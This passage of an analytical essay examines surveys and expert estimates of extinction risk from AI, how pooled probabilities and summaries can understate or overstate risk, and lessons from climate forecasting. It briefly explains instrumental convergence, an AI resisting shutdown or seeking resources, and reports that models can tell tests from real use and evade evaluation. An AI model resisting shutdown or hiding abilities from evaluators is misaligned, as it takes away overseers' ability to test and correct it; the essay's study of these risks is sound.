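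Researchers may also be bad at expressing small probabilities. Ezra Karger and colleagues gave one group of people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages, as Grace recounts in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. If AI researchers reacted the same way, 5% would become roughly one in 20 million.

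Grace doubts that they would. She knows of only one such result, and she argues that a person who means a tiny probability but feels obliged to give a whole number would enter 0% or 1%. She adds that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher estimates. These are good reasons to doubt that 5% means one in 20 million, but they don't show that 5% is a stable estimate. AI Impacts already assigns wordings at random, so it could test this by giving some respondents the "1 in X" form.

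Readers can also misunderstand what the number refers to. In January 2024, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The AI Impacts survey had asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Grace acknowledges that she doesn't know how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and that the share may be low because some respondents described other outcomes in their comments. She accepts that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

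"Catastrophic" is an even looser term. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continued. Examples of such harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A financial crash could cause losses that large without killing anyone. "Experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2031" would be a fair headline, but readers who had just seen stories about extinction would probably misunderstand it.

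Researchers' opinions on what to do also vary with the question. In 2024, AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. About a third chose a faster pace, and as many chose a slower one. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) describes a newer survey, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models. The events of 2026 may have changed minds, but a researcher could also want companies to slow work on their most advanced models and still welcome faster progress in AI for medicine.

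### Who chooses to answer

Thomas Dietterich, who served on AAAI's 2009 and 2025 panels, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build HLMI, which not every researcher expects. He said almost any result from such questions could support alarming conclusions.

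His objection to the question about HLMI's effects is fair, but it doesn't apply to the general extinction question, which includes no such assumption and produced the same 5% median. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents did "a careful risk analysis", which is harder to answer because nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted taking part, partly because the questions didn't say how AI would cause extinction. A respondent who imagines engineered viruses and one who imagines a slow loss of political power may both write "5%", even though they have very different scenarios in mind.

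If researchers who dislike the questions don't answer them, the remaining answers will look more worried than the field is. To try to prevent this, Grace's team described the subject in the 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and paid respondents $50. Of the people who answered any question, 95% reached the end. The best evidence against this bias comes from respondents who said they had thought "little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so enthusiasts for AI safety can't have produced the result.

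But this evidence also supports Dietterich. If people who can't remember thinking about the subject give the same answer as everyone else, the median doesn't reflect much expertise. Grace replies that the numbers are valuable even as rough guesses. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried, and a survey can show that this is false without producing a reliable forecast.

Researchers may ignore the survey for other reasons too. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she seldom answers strangers who ask her for more work. She suspected that junior people with less email were more likely to reply. She also objected that AI Impacts didn't invite authors from conferences on AI ethics. These omissions could make the sample more worried about extinction than the whole field, but other omissions have the opposite effect. Researchers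 at the leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts recruits, and some of the most worried people who spoke out in 2026 work at those companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

Most researchers invited to these surveys don't reply. AI Impacts had a response rate of 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, when it wrote to 19,874 addresses. The UCL team reports a rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire. It analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those it invited, and offered them no payment. Anyone who dismisses AI Impacts' 2024 results because too few people replied should be at least as doubtful about UCL's.

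In the 2024 round, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered the extinction question put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. That means at least about 760 published AI researchers held this view, which is too many to dismiss as a few eccentrics. But they are less than 4% of the people AI Impacts contacted, so concluding that half of all AI researchers agree requires assuming that those who didn't answer have similar views.

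Self-selected groups with an interest in the subject give much higher estimates. At a 2026 summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, 59 attendees gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% among the audience at a Harvard event, who answered a question very like AI Impacts' general version. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half in the video testimonies that Palisade Research published in September 2026. Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts, and safety staff were overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

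### Agreeing with a statement

Surveys can also ask people whether they agree with a statement, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) did with 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students. Of these, 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, since the figures add up to 121%. A person can consistently think that a danger deserves her colleagues' attention and that people exaggerate it. A headline that reported only one of the figures would hide this overlap.

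Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue some of the same intermediate goals whatever their final goals are. For example, a robot that has to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. A capable system might also seek money and computing power because they are useful for many purposes. Many arguments that AI could escape human control start from this idea.

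Field wrote in his abstract that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. His detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract therefore makes the experts look more ignorant than they were, though most did know very little about the term. Some may have known the idea without its name, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

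Respondents who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The correlation is weak (–0.23), and people who were already worried may have been more likely to read about safety. About 9% of his respondents were safety researchers, mostly recruited through a safety fellowship programme. They knew the vocabulary and were much more worried than the academics and engineers, so they may account for part of the correlation. Field also had people read short texts about AI, several of which warned of its dangers, and their opinions hardly changed. This is slight evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, since one short text is a weak test.

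### Etzioni's poll of 2016

AI researchers were already arguing about such inferences in 2016. Oren Etzioni, who had served on the 2009 panel, asked 193 fellows of AAAI, researchers the society had honoured for their work, when they thought superintelligence would arrive. Eighty replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never".

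Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He based this claim on experts' estimates of when superintelligence would arrive, treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's reasoning counted one of the best-known advocates of concern as evidence against it. By the same logic, they wrote, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change if most experts think they are more than 25 years away. They added that the same replies could have supported the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI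 is inevitable".

Dafoe and Russell preferred a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers on the effects of human-level AI, which Bostrom had cited in *Superintelligence*. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that the effects would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". This question did measure concern, but it combined existential catastrophe with outcomes that were merely bad, so we can't conclude from it that half of the respondents saw a 15% chance of extinction.

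In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He welcomed the agreement that scientists should assess the risk using data, said his article had offered unique data, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He didn't defend drawing a conclusion about the threat from answers about timing. His poll was still useful evidence about timing, which affects how urgently society needs to act, and it would have supported a headline about timing.

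For each of the main surveys, the table below gives a headline that the answers support and a conclusion that goes beyond them. AAAI's 2025 question about scaling would fit the same pattern.

| Question asked | Result | Headline it supports | Inference it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues: what one thing most worries you about AI? | 3.4% of answers named existential risk | Few AI researchers surveyed worry most about extinction | Few think extinction is a real possibility |
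| AI Impacts, 2024: how likely is extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? | 51% gave at least 10% | Half of AI researchers surveyed see at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment | Half of all AI researchers worry most about extinction |
| Field: should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agreed | Most experts surveyed want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously | Most expect a catastrophe |
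| Etzioni, 2016: when will superintelligence arrive? | 92.5% said in more than 25 years or never | Leading AI researchers surveyed don't expect superintelligence soon | They don't consider it a threat |

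## The argument that a moderate conclusion can understate risk

The AAAI panel's phrase "low likelihood" may have been a fair description of what most of its members thought in 2009. A summary can describe the majority fairly and still leave the public with too low an estimate of the danger. The argument for this has four steps:

1. How much attention a danger deserves depends on its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause, which is called the expected loss.
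2. When experts disagree, a moderate summary gives the typical estimate and leaves out the few that are much higher.
3. When the possible loss is extreme, those few high estimates can account for most of the expected loss.
4. A summary can therefore be true of the typical expert and still understate the risk.

Step 1 is ordinary risk management. An engineer who estimates a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse this year can truthfully tell the town council that it will probably stand, but the council should still close the bridge. Bengio applies the same rule to AI in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he argues that experts who disagree about the probability of extinction can still agree that it needs special attention, "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". Steps 2 and 3 are easier to judge with numbers.

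### Ten experts and three averages

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. Six say 0.1%, two say 1%, one says 10% and one says 50%. There are at least three reasonable ways of pooling these answers into one number.

The median is 0.1%, since the fifth and sixth answers are both 0.1%. People defend the median because no single expert can move it far, whether by carelessness or by showing off, and because it reflects what a typical member thinks. But it doesn't depend on how far away the other answers are. If the four more worried experts had all said 99%, the median would still be 0.1%.

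The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is about 6.3%. It is the right way to combine the estimates if you believe one of the experts is correct but have no idea which. Each estimate then has a one in ten chance of being correct, and weighting the estimates by that chance gives the mean.

The geometric mean of odds starts by converting each probability to odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. So 50% becomes 1, 10% becomes 1/9, 1% becomes 1/99 and 0.1% becomes 1/999. Multiplying the ten odds together and taking the tenth root gives about 0.005, which is a probability of about 0.5%. This method treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as roughly equal to the step from 1% to 10%, which makes sense if experts tend to be wrong by some factor rather than by some number of percentage points.

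The geometric mean of odds also handles new evidence consistently. If new evidence doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds double too, so the result is the same whether the experts revise their answers before or after pooling. With the arithmetic mean, revising first gives 9.0% and pooling first gives 11.8%. But the geometric mean has a serious weakness, because a single expert who says 0% makes the pooled answer 0%, whatever the other nine think.

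| Method | Pooled estimate | Expected deaths among 8 billion people | Estimate without the 50% expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 8 million | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.5% | 40 million | 0.3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 6.3% | 500 million | 1.4% |

"Low likelihood" is a natural description of 0.1%. Some people would also call 6.3% low, but few listeners would guess that the phrase covered about one chance in 16. If we use the arithmetic mean, the one estimate of 50% accounts for 80% of the expected loss, while the estimates of the six experts in the majority together account for less than 1%. A summary of the majority view would then describe the estimates that contribute least to the total.

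Someone who prefers the median can reject step 3, because the size of the high estimates doesn't affect the median. The argument therefore depends on how much weight the worried minority deserves, which can't be calculated. The panel could avoid the choice by publishing all ten answers in one sentence.

The same reasoning can show that a summary overstates a risk. If six experts put the risk at 50%, two at 10%, one at 1% and one at 0.1%, the median is 50% but the mean is 32%. A group of mostly worried people could mislead the public by reporting its typical view.

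### Zero, the midpoint and missing evidence

People who complain that a moderate conclusion understates a risk may have one of three mistakes in mind.

Reporting a small probability as zero understates the risk. "Experts consider it very unlikely" easily becomes "experts say it won't happen". In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most people have no training in handling very small numbers and put them in categories such as "insignificantly small". A speaker can reduce this error by stating the probability, the period it covers and the size of the loss together.

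Reporting a wide range as its midpoint can also understate risk. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 50%, "about 25%" matches neither estimate. It also suggests that the experts broadly agree, when at least one must be badly wrong. The public would learn more from both figures and the reasons behind them.

The last way to understate risk is to report "no evidence of danger" as "evidence of no danger". Finding nothing is reassuring only if the search would probably have found the danger. Suppose one AI model in ten is dangerous. If a test catches 90% of dangerous models and never gives a false alarm, a model that passes has only about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the test catches only 20% of them, the chance is still about 8%. Bengio's team warned in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous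 abilities before release. Passing a safety test is therefore less reassuring than it was when models couldn't recognise one.

### What happened in climate science

Climate scientists have argued about understatement for decades, and they can compare some of their old forecasts with what happened. James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, had said that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. In a court case between carmakers and California's air regulator, a lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. He couldn't name anyone on the spot, although colleagues had sounded deeply concerned in conversations and emails.

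In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) blamed his colleagues' silence about sea level rise on pressure to be cautious. In 1978 John Mercer had warned that global warming could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, even though nobody yet knew who was right. He also thought cautious scientists got research money more easily. In 1981 his own group described the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, and the US Department of Energy then reversed a decision to fund the group. Hansen conceded that he could not prove reticence explained his colleagues' silence, and the explanation suited him because it made his isolated position look candid.

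His best example was a forecast by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2007 it projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres this century. The IPCC's scientists said openly that they had left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because they could not estimate them. Journalists still wrote about "reduced" predictions. The range covered only part of the problem but gave the impression that the whole problem was moderate.

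The scientists could have used the existing ice models with a warning attached, given several rough estimates, or presented their range as a probable minimum. Instead they assumed that the ice would keep flowing into the sea at about its current rate. Richard Alley, a lead author, said they didn't know enough to give an answer, which is a respectable reason for leaving out a number. But readers who saw the range would have found it hard to remember what it left out. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres.

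*Climate change prediction*, a 2013 paper by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, examined the common accusation that climate scientists exaggerate. It reviewed earlier studies comparing IPCC projections with observations. In 2001 the IPCC had projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than any of the IPCC's models had simulated. Warming since 1990 was in the upper part of the projected range. The IPCC's conclusions on hurricanes were close to those of a later group of ten experts with widely differing views.

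But the IPCC's first report, published in 1990, overestimated warming, and its median projection for sea level was also too high. Several of the studies used the same measurements, so they aren't fully independent. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that they covered only a small share of all climate projections and that other explanations were possible. Still, the studies contradict the claim that the IPCC routinely exaggerated.

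They called the pattern "erring on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint and therefore demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. Scientists specifically fear raising a false alarm. A general fear of being wrong wouldn't explain the pattern, because it would discourage low estimates as much as high ones.

In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of trying to create panic, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for being too calm.

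Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists who had worked on ozone and on the West Antarctic ice sheet. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' own best guesses about future climate were often more pessimistic than those in the IPCC's reports. The West Antarctic case led them to suspect that the bias is stronger in groups writing an assessment than in scientists working alone, though they called for more research.

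Readers who know that scientists hold back still don't know how far to correct their estimates. Hansen supposed that melting ice sheets would add one centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that this contribution would double every decade, which adds up to about five metres by 2095. He admitted that he couldn't prove the doubling time. *Paleoclimate Implications for Human-Made Climate Change* (2011) acknowledges that the result disagreed with all other projections. One of these gave 0.9 to 1.3 metres by 2100 for a middle scenario.

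### Does the finding carry over to AI?

AI researchers show some of the same restraint. Russell and Conitzer wrote in AAAI's 2025 report that their colleagues had learned to avoid speculating about the future. Researchers have also underestimated progress. According to Bengio, most of them, including himself, did not expect abilities like ChatGPT's for decades. But a person can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

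The comparison with sea-level forecasts is limited in two major ways. Satellites and tide gauges can show that a forecast was too low, but there are no past outcomes against which to check a probability of extinction from AI. Ice sheets also follow known physics and left traces of how they behaved in earlier warm periods, while researchers have no earlier superintelligent machines to study.

The incentives in AI also differ, because researchers were embarrassed in the past mainly by promising too much, and some companies may profit from sounding dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason to expect estimates of existential risk to be too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and they then spend their careers among others who believe it. They add that in AI safety circles, giving a high probability of doom has become a way to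 show commitment to the cause.

"Least drama" also cannot serve as a general rule for interpreting what experts say. If readers treated every calm assessment as a sign that experts were holding something back, no finding could reassure them. Brysse and colleagues had measurements that showed the direction of the error in particular forecasts. Without similar evidence for AI, the climate research is a reason to check for understatement, but not to raise anyone's estimate of the risk.

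### Are the numbers worth anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, because nobody has a sound way to produce them.

Forecasters usually start from similar past events. For example, an insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. To estimate the risk that AI causes human extinction, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these helps much in predicting whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

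A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists can work out how often large impacts should occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and can calculate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on inventions and political decisions that nobody can model in this way. Estimates of it therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe them as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

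The judgements also differ widely. In late 2022 the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events) spent months trying to persuade each other. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less.

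A forecaster's good track record can't show whether to trust their estimate of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. The first is clearly better, but their forecasts differ only for events with a probability below 1%. Under one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart reliably, and under another about a trillion. Someone who has predicted elections accurately could therefore be overestimating the risk of extinction a thousandfold without anyone noticing.

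Pooling doesn't solve this problem if the forecasters share a bias, because the average of ten guesses based on the same intuition is still a guess. According to this objection, the invented panel's figures of 0.1%, 0.5% and 6.3% are all meaningless, and the arithmetic makes them look more scientific than they are.

This is a strong objection to quoting "10%" as if somebody had measured it, but it counts equally against "low likelihood". If experts have no sound basis for a number, they can't justify telling the public that it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor claimed that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader commenting on their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk.

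Their partial answer is that a government needs a justification that reasonable people can accept before it limits anyone's freedom, so those who want restrictions must defend their estimates. For the same reason, they decided not to examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk. Bengio puts the burden of proof on the other side. Because the stakes are so high, he wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". People who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about who has the burden of proof, because some worry more about needless restrictions and others about an irreversible mistake.

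Bengio is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor on survey estimates of the risk. He trusts the 5% median from AI Impacts' 2023 survey only to some extent, much as he would trust economists' long-range forecasts, and agrees that it shouldn't be the only basis for policy. He still takes it as a signal, because experts' intuitions can reflect real understanding. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore such surveys and choose policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

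### Tiny chances, outliers and the possibility that the majority is right

Step 1 can also lead to implausible conclusions. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero makes preventing it more important than everything else. Blaise Pascal argued this way in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God, since even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. The same reasoning would require governments to spend everything on preventing an alien invasion. It also can't settle what to do about AI, because halting AI might have some tiny chance of dooming humanity too, for instance by depriving it of a technology that would have stopped a plague.

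Bengio replies that 5% isn't a tiny probability and that the losses needn't be infinite. The second point helps more, since it doesn't rely on a disputed survey. If the loss is the death of 8 billion people, a 0.1% chance means 8 million expected deaths, which would justify serious effort. A one-in-a-billion chance means eight expected deaths, and most governments would sensibly turn to other problems. So when the loss is finite, a small enough probability can make a danger unimportant. Some of the most worried people, such as Nate Soares, also dislike appeals to small probabilities, because they think the probability of disaster is large.

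The invented panel also shows how easily one person can dominate an arithmetic mean. Without the expert who said 50%, the mean falls from 6.3% to 1.4%. If she had said 99%, it would have risen to about 11%. Adding ten people who say 0.1% would halve it to 3.2% without any new evidence about AI. An expert who wanted to influence the result would therefore have an incentive to give an extreme answer. A chair who declines to publish a mean may be trying to stop one colleague's eccentric opinion from misleading the public, rather than trying to conceal a danger.

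The majority may also be right. The six experts who estimated 0.1% may have found a mistake in the reasoning of the four who gave higher estimates. In that case the best estimate is about 0.1%, and a moderate summary doesn't understate the risk. It does leave out a disagreement that readers may want to know about, but only the minority's reasons, and not its existence, could justify a higher estimate.

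A correct low estimate can still mislead if the speaker leaves out the assumptions behind it. An expert might say 0.1% because she expects companies and governments to work hard on safety. If the public hears only the number and concludes that this work is unnecessary, the work may not get done, and the estimate may no longer hold. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that people who estimate the risk of AI doom rarely specify how much preventive effort they are assuming.

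### Two groups that barely moved

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about existential risk from AI and 11 sceptics, to find out why informed people disagree so much about it. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field.

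Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for events that could happen before 2030 and would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant. They forecast the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

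The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The groups' deeper differences were about how the world works. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals disappeared. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. Most of their disagreement wasn't about the next few years either. One of the most informative questions was whether evaluators would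 find by 2030 that AI systems could operate on their own and resist being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

A journalist who wanted a neutral figure might average the two final medians and report 10%. The geometric mean of odds looks just as neutral but gives 1.7%, about six times lower. Choosing between them requires an opinion about how the two groups are likely to be wrong, which eight weeks of debate failed to settle. Both figures are far from what either group typically believed. Because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly, an average of the two groups wouldn't show what AI experts in general think.

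Many of the sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high, and one said that a 1% risk was a high risk, so it would also be wrong to report that they saw no danger. The groups' forecasts were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a broader set of disasters, including huge falls in population and widespread misery. The sceptics' median was then 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. A reporter who wrote that sceptics considered disaster from AI unlikely, without giving the time period or the kinds of disaster, would leave out most of what they told the institute.

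### How the International AI Safety Report states disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows how a large group can write about this risk without settling on a middle position. Bengio chaired it, Kapoor was one of the writers, and the senior advisers included Narayanan, Hinton, Russell and Dietterich. They disagree sharply about extinction, and the report carries a disclaimer that the text doesn't necessarily represent any one contributor's views.

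On loss of control, they wrote that expert opinion "varies greatly". Some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe. The second view is the expected-loss argument in ordinary language. They noted that some experts take extinction seriously as a possible outcome, and described the risk as having "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". Readers in 2009 could tell much less from Horvitz and Selman's phrase "overall skepticism" that anyone disagreed.

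The contributors also explained why experts disagree. For people to lose control, AI systems would need sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them against human intentions, and access to settings where they could do harm. Experts differ on all three. Those who find catastrophe implausible argue either that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Readers can look for evidence on each of these claims, which they can't do if they are told only that the risk is low.

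The contributors also judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but that the relevant abilities were improving and nobody knew when they might become dangerous. They warned policymakers that acting too early could lock in ineffective rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence could leave society exposed. They used evidence published before December 2025, so their judgement predates the attack on Hugging Face.

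This way of writing has drawbacks. The contributors didn't say how many experts hold each position, so a reader could imagine an even split or a lone dissenter. "Sufficiently likely" could mean 1% or 50%. A politician who wants to do nothing can accurately quote the experts who find the danger implausible, and a campaigner can just as accurately quote the others.

The section on loss of control contains no probability, but the contributors worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to forecast what AI will be able to do. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, since people can eventually check such forecasts and learn which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor add that these forecasts need careful definitions. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined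 this as passing graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

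## What audiences take away from warnings and reassurances

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive, according to *Big bang, low bar*, an essay whose author disagrees with them. A House of Lords committee also thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, but it didn't rule out a catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

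### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Ordinary readers who hear that AI may kill everyone might stop caring about biased software. Talk of extinction might also distract ministers and funders, who have limited time and money. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim about ordinary readers.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third another 4,800 Americans. One group saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about catastrophic risks from AI. Another group saw five about present harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the tone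 would be the same across subjects.

Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Either increase is about what would result if one person in four raised their rating by a point and the rest didn't change theirs. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the increase was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

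Reading about catastrophe didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first study, people who read about catastrophe rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms too. The best evidence for distraction comes from the second study, where those who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The third and largest study found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. A calculation from the published figures suggests that any fall was about 0.2 points at most.

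In the third study, participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of the two about equally. The argument from expected loss assumes that listeners who hear a small probability of extinction will also consider how much worse extinction would be than other harms. The ratings don't show that these participants did so, though they may have, since a ten-point scale leaves little room to record such a difference.

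The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't immediately make people care less about present harms. They don't show what years of such coverage would do, because participants saw five headlines and answered questions in the same survey. Hoes put the conclusion modestly, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing attention to present problems.

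The experiments also don't measure the attention of legislators or funders. Survey respondents can rate every danger highly, but a parliamentary committee has to divide its time between extinction and other dangers, such as discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, therefore leaves open whether extinction talk affects funding, political agendas and regulators' priorities.

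Anyone who claims that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms must also show that the talk caused the neglect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that warnings of extinction increase hype and investment, and offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the resulting rush of development made people worry. Researchers could look for distraction more directly by counting hearings, bills and grants on present harms before and after the extinction statement of May 2023.

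### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens everyone's lives. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Attendees estimated the risk on their phones before and after the event. Kestin and Soares published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

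About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change. People chose among seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint, so the median could only stay at 50% or jump by 20 points. Fifty-four of the 89 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

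Newcomers were the most likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised their estimates and 3% lowered them. Of the ten people who described themselves as experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Two people are too few to show that experts found the talk unconvincing, and their expertise was self-reported. They may have heard the arguments before. The forecasters who debated AI risk for eight weeks in 2023 were also well informed, and they barely changed their estimates either.

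This audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised people's estimates. Forty people answered only the first survey. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the remaining answers would exaggerate the talk's effect.

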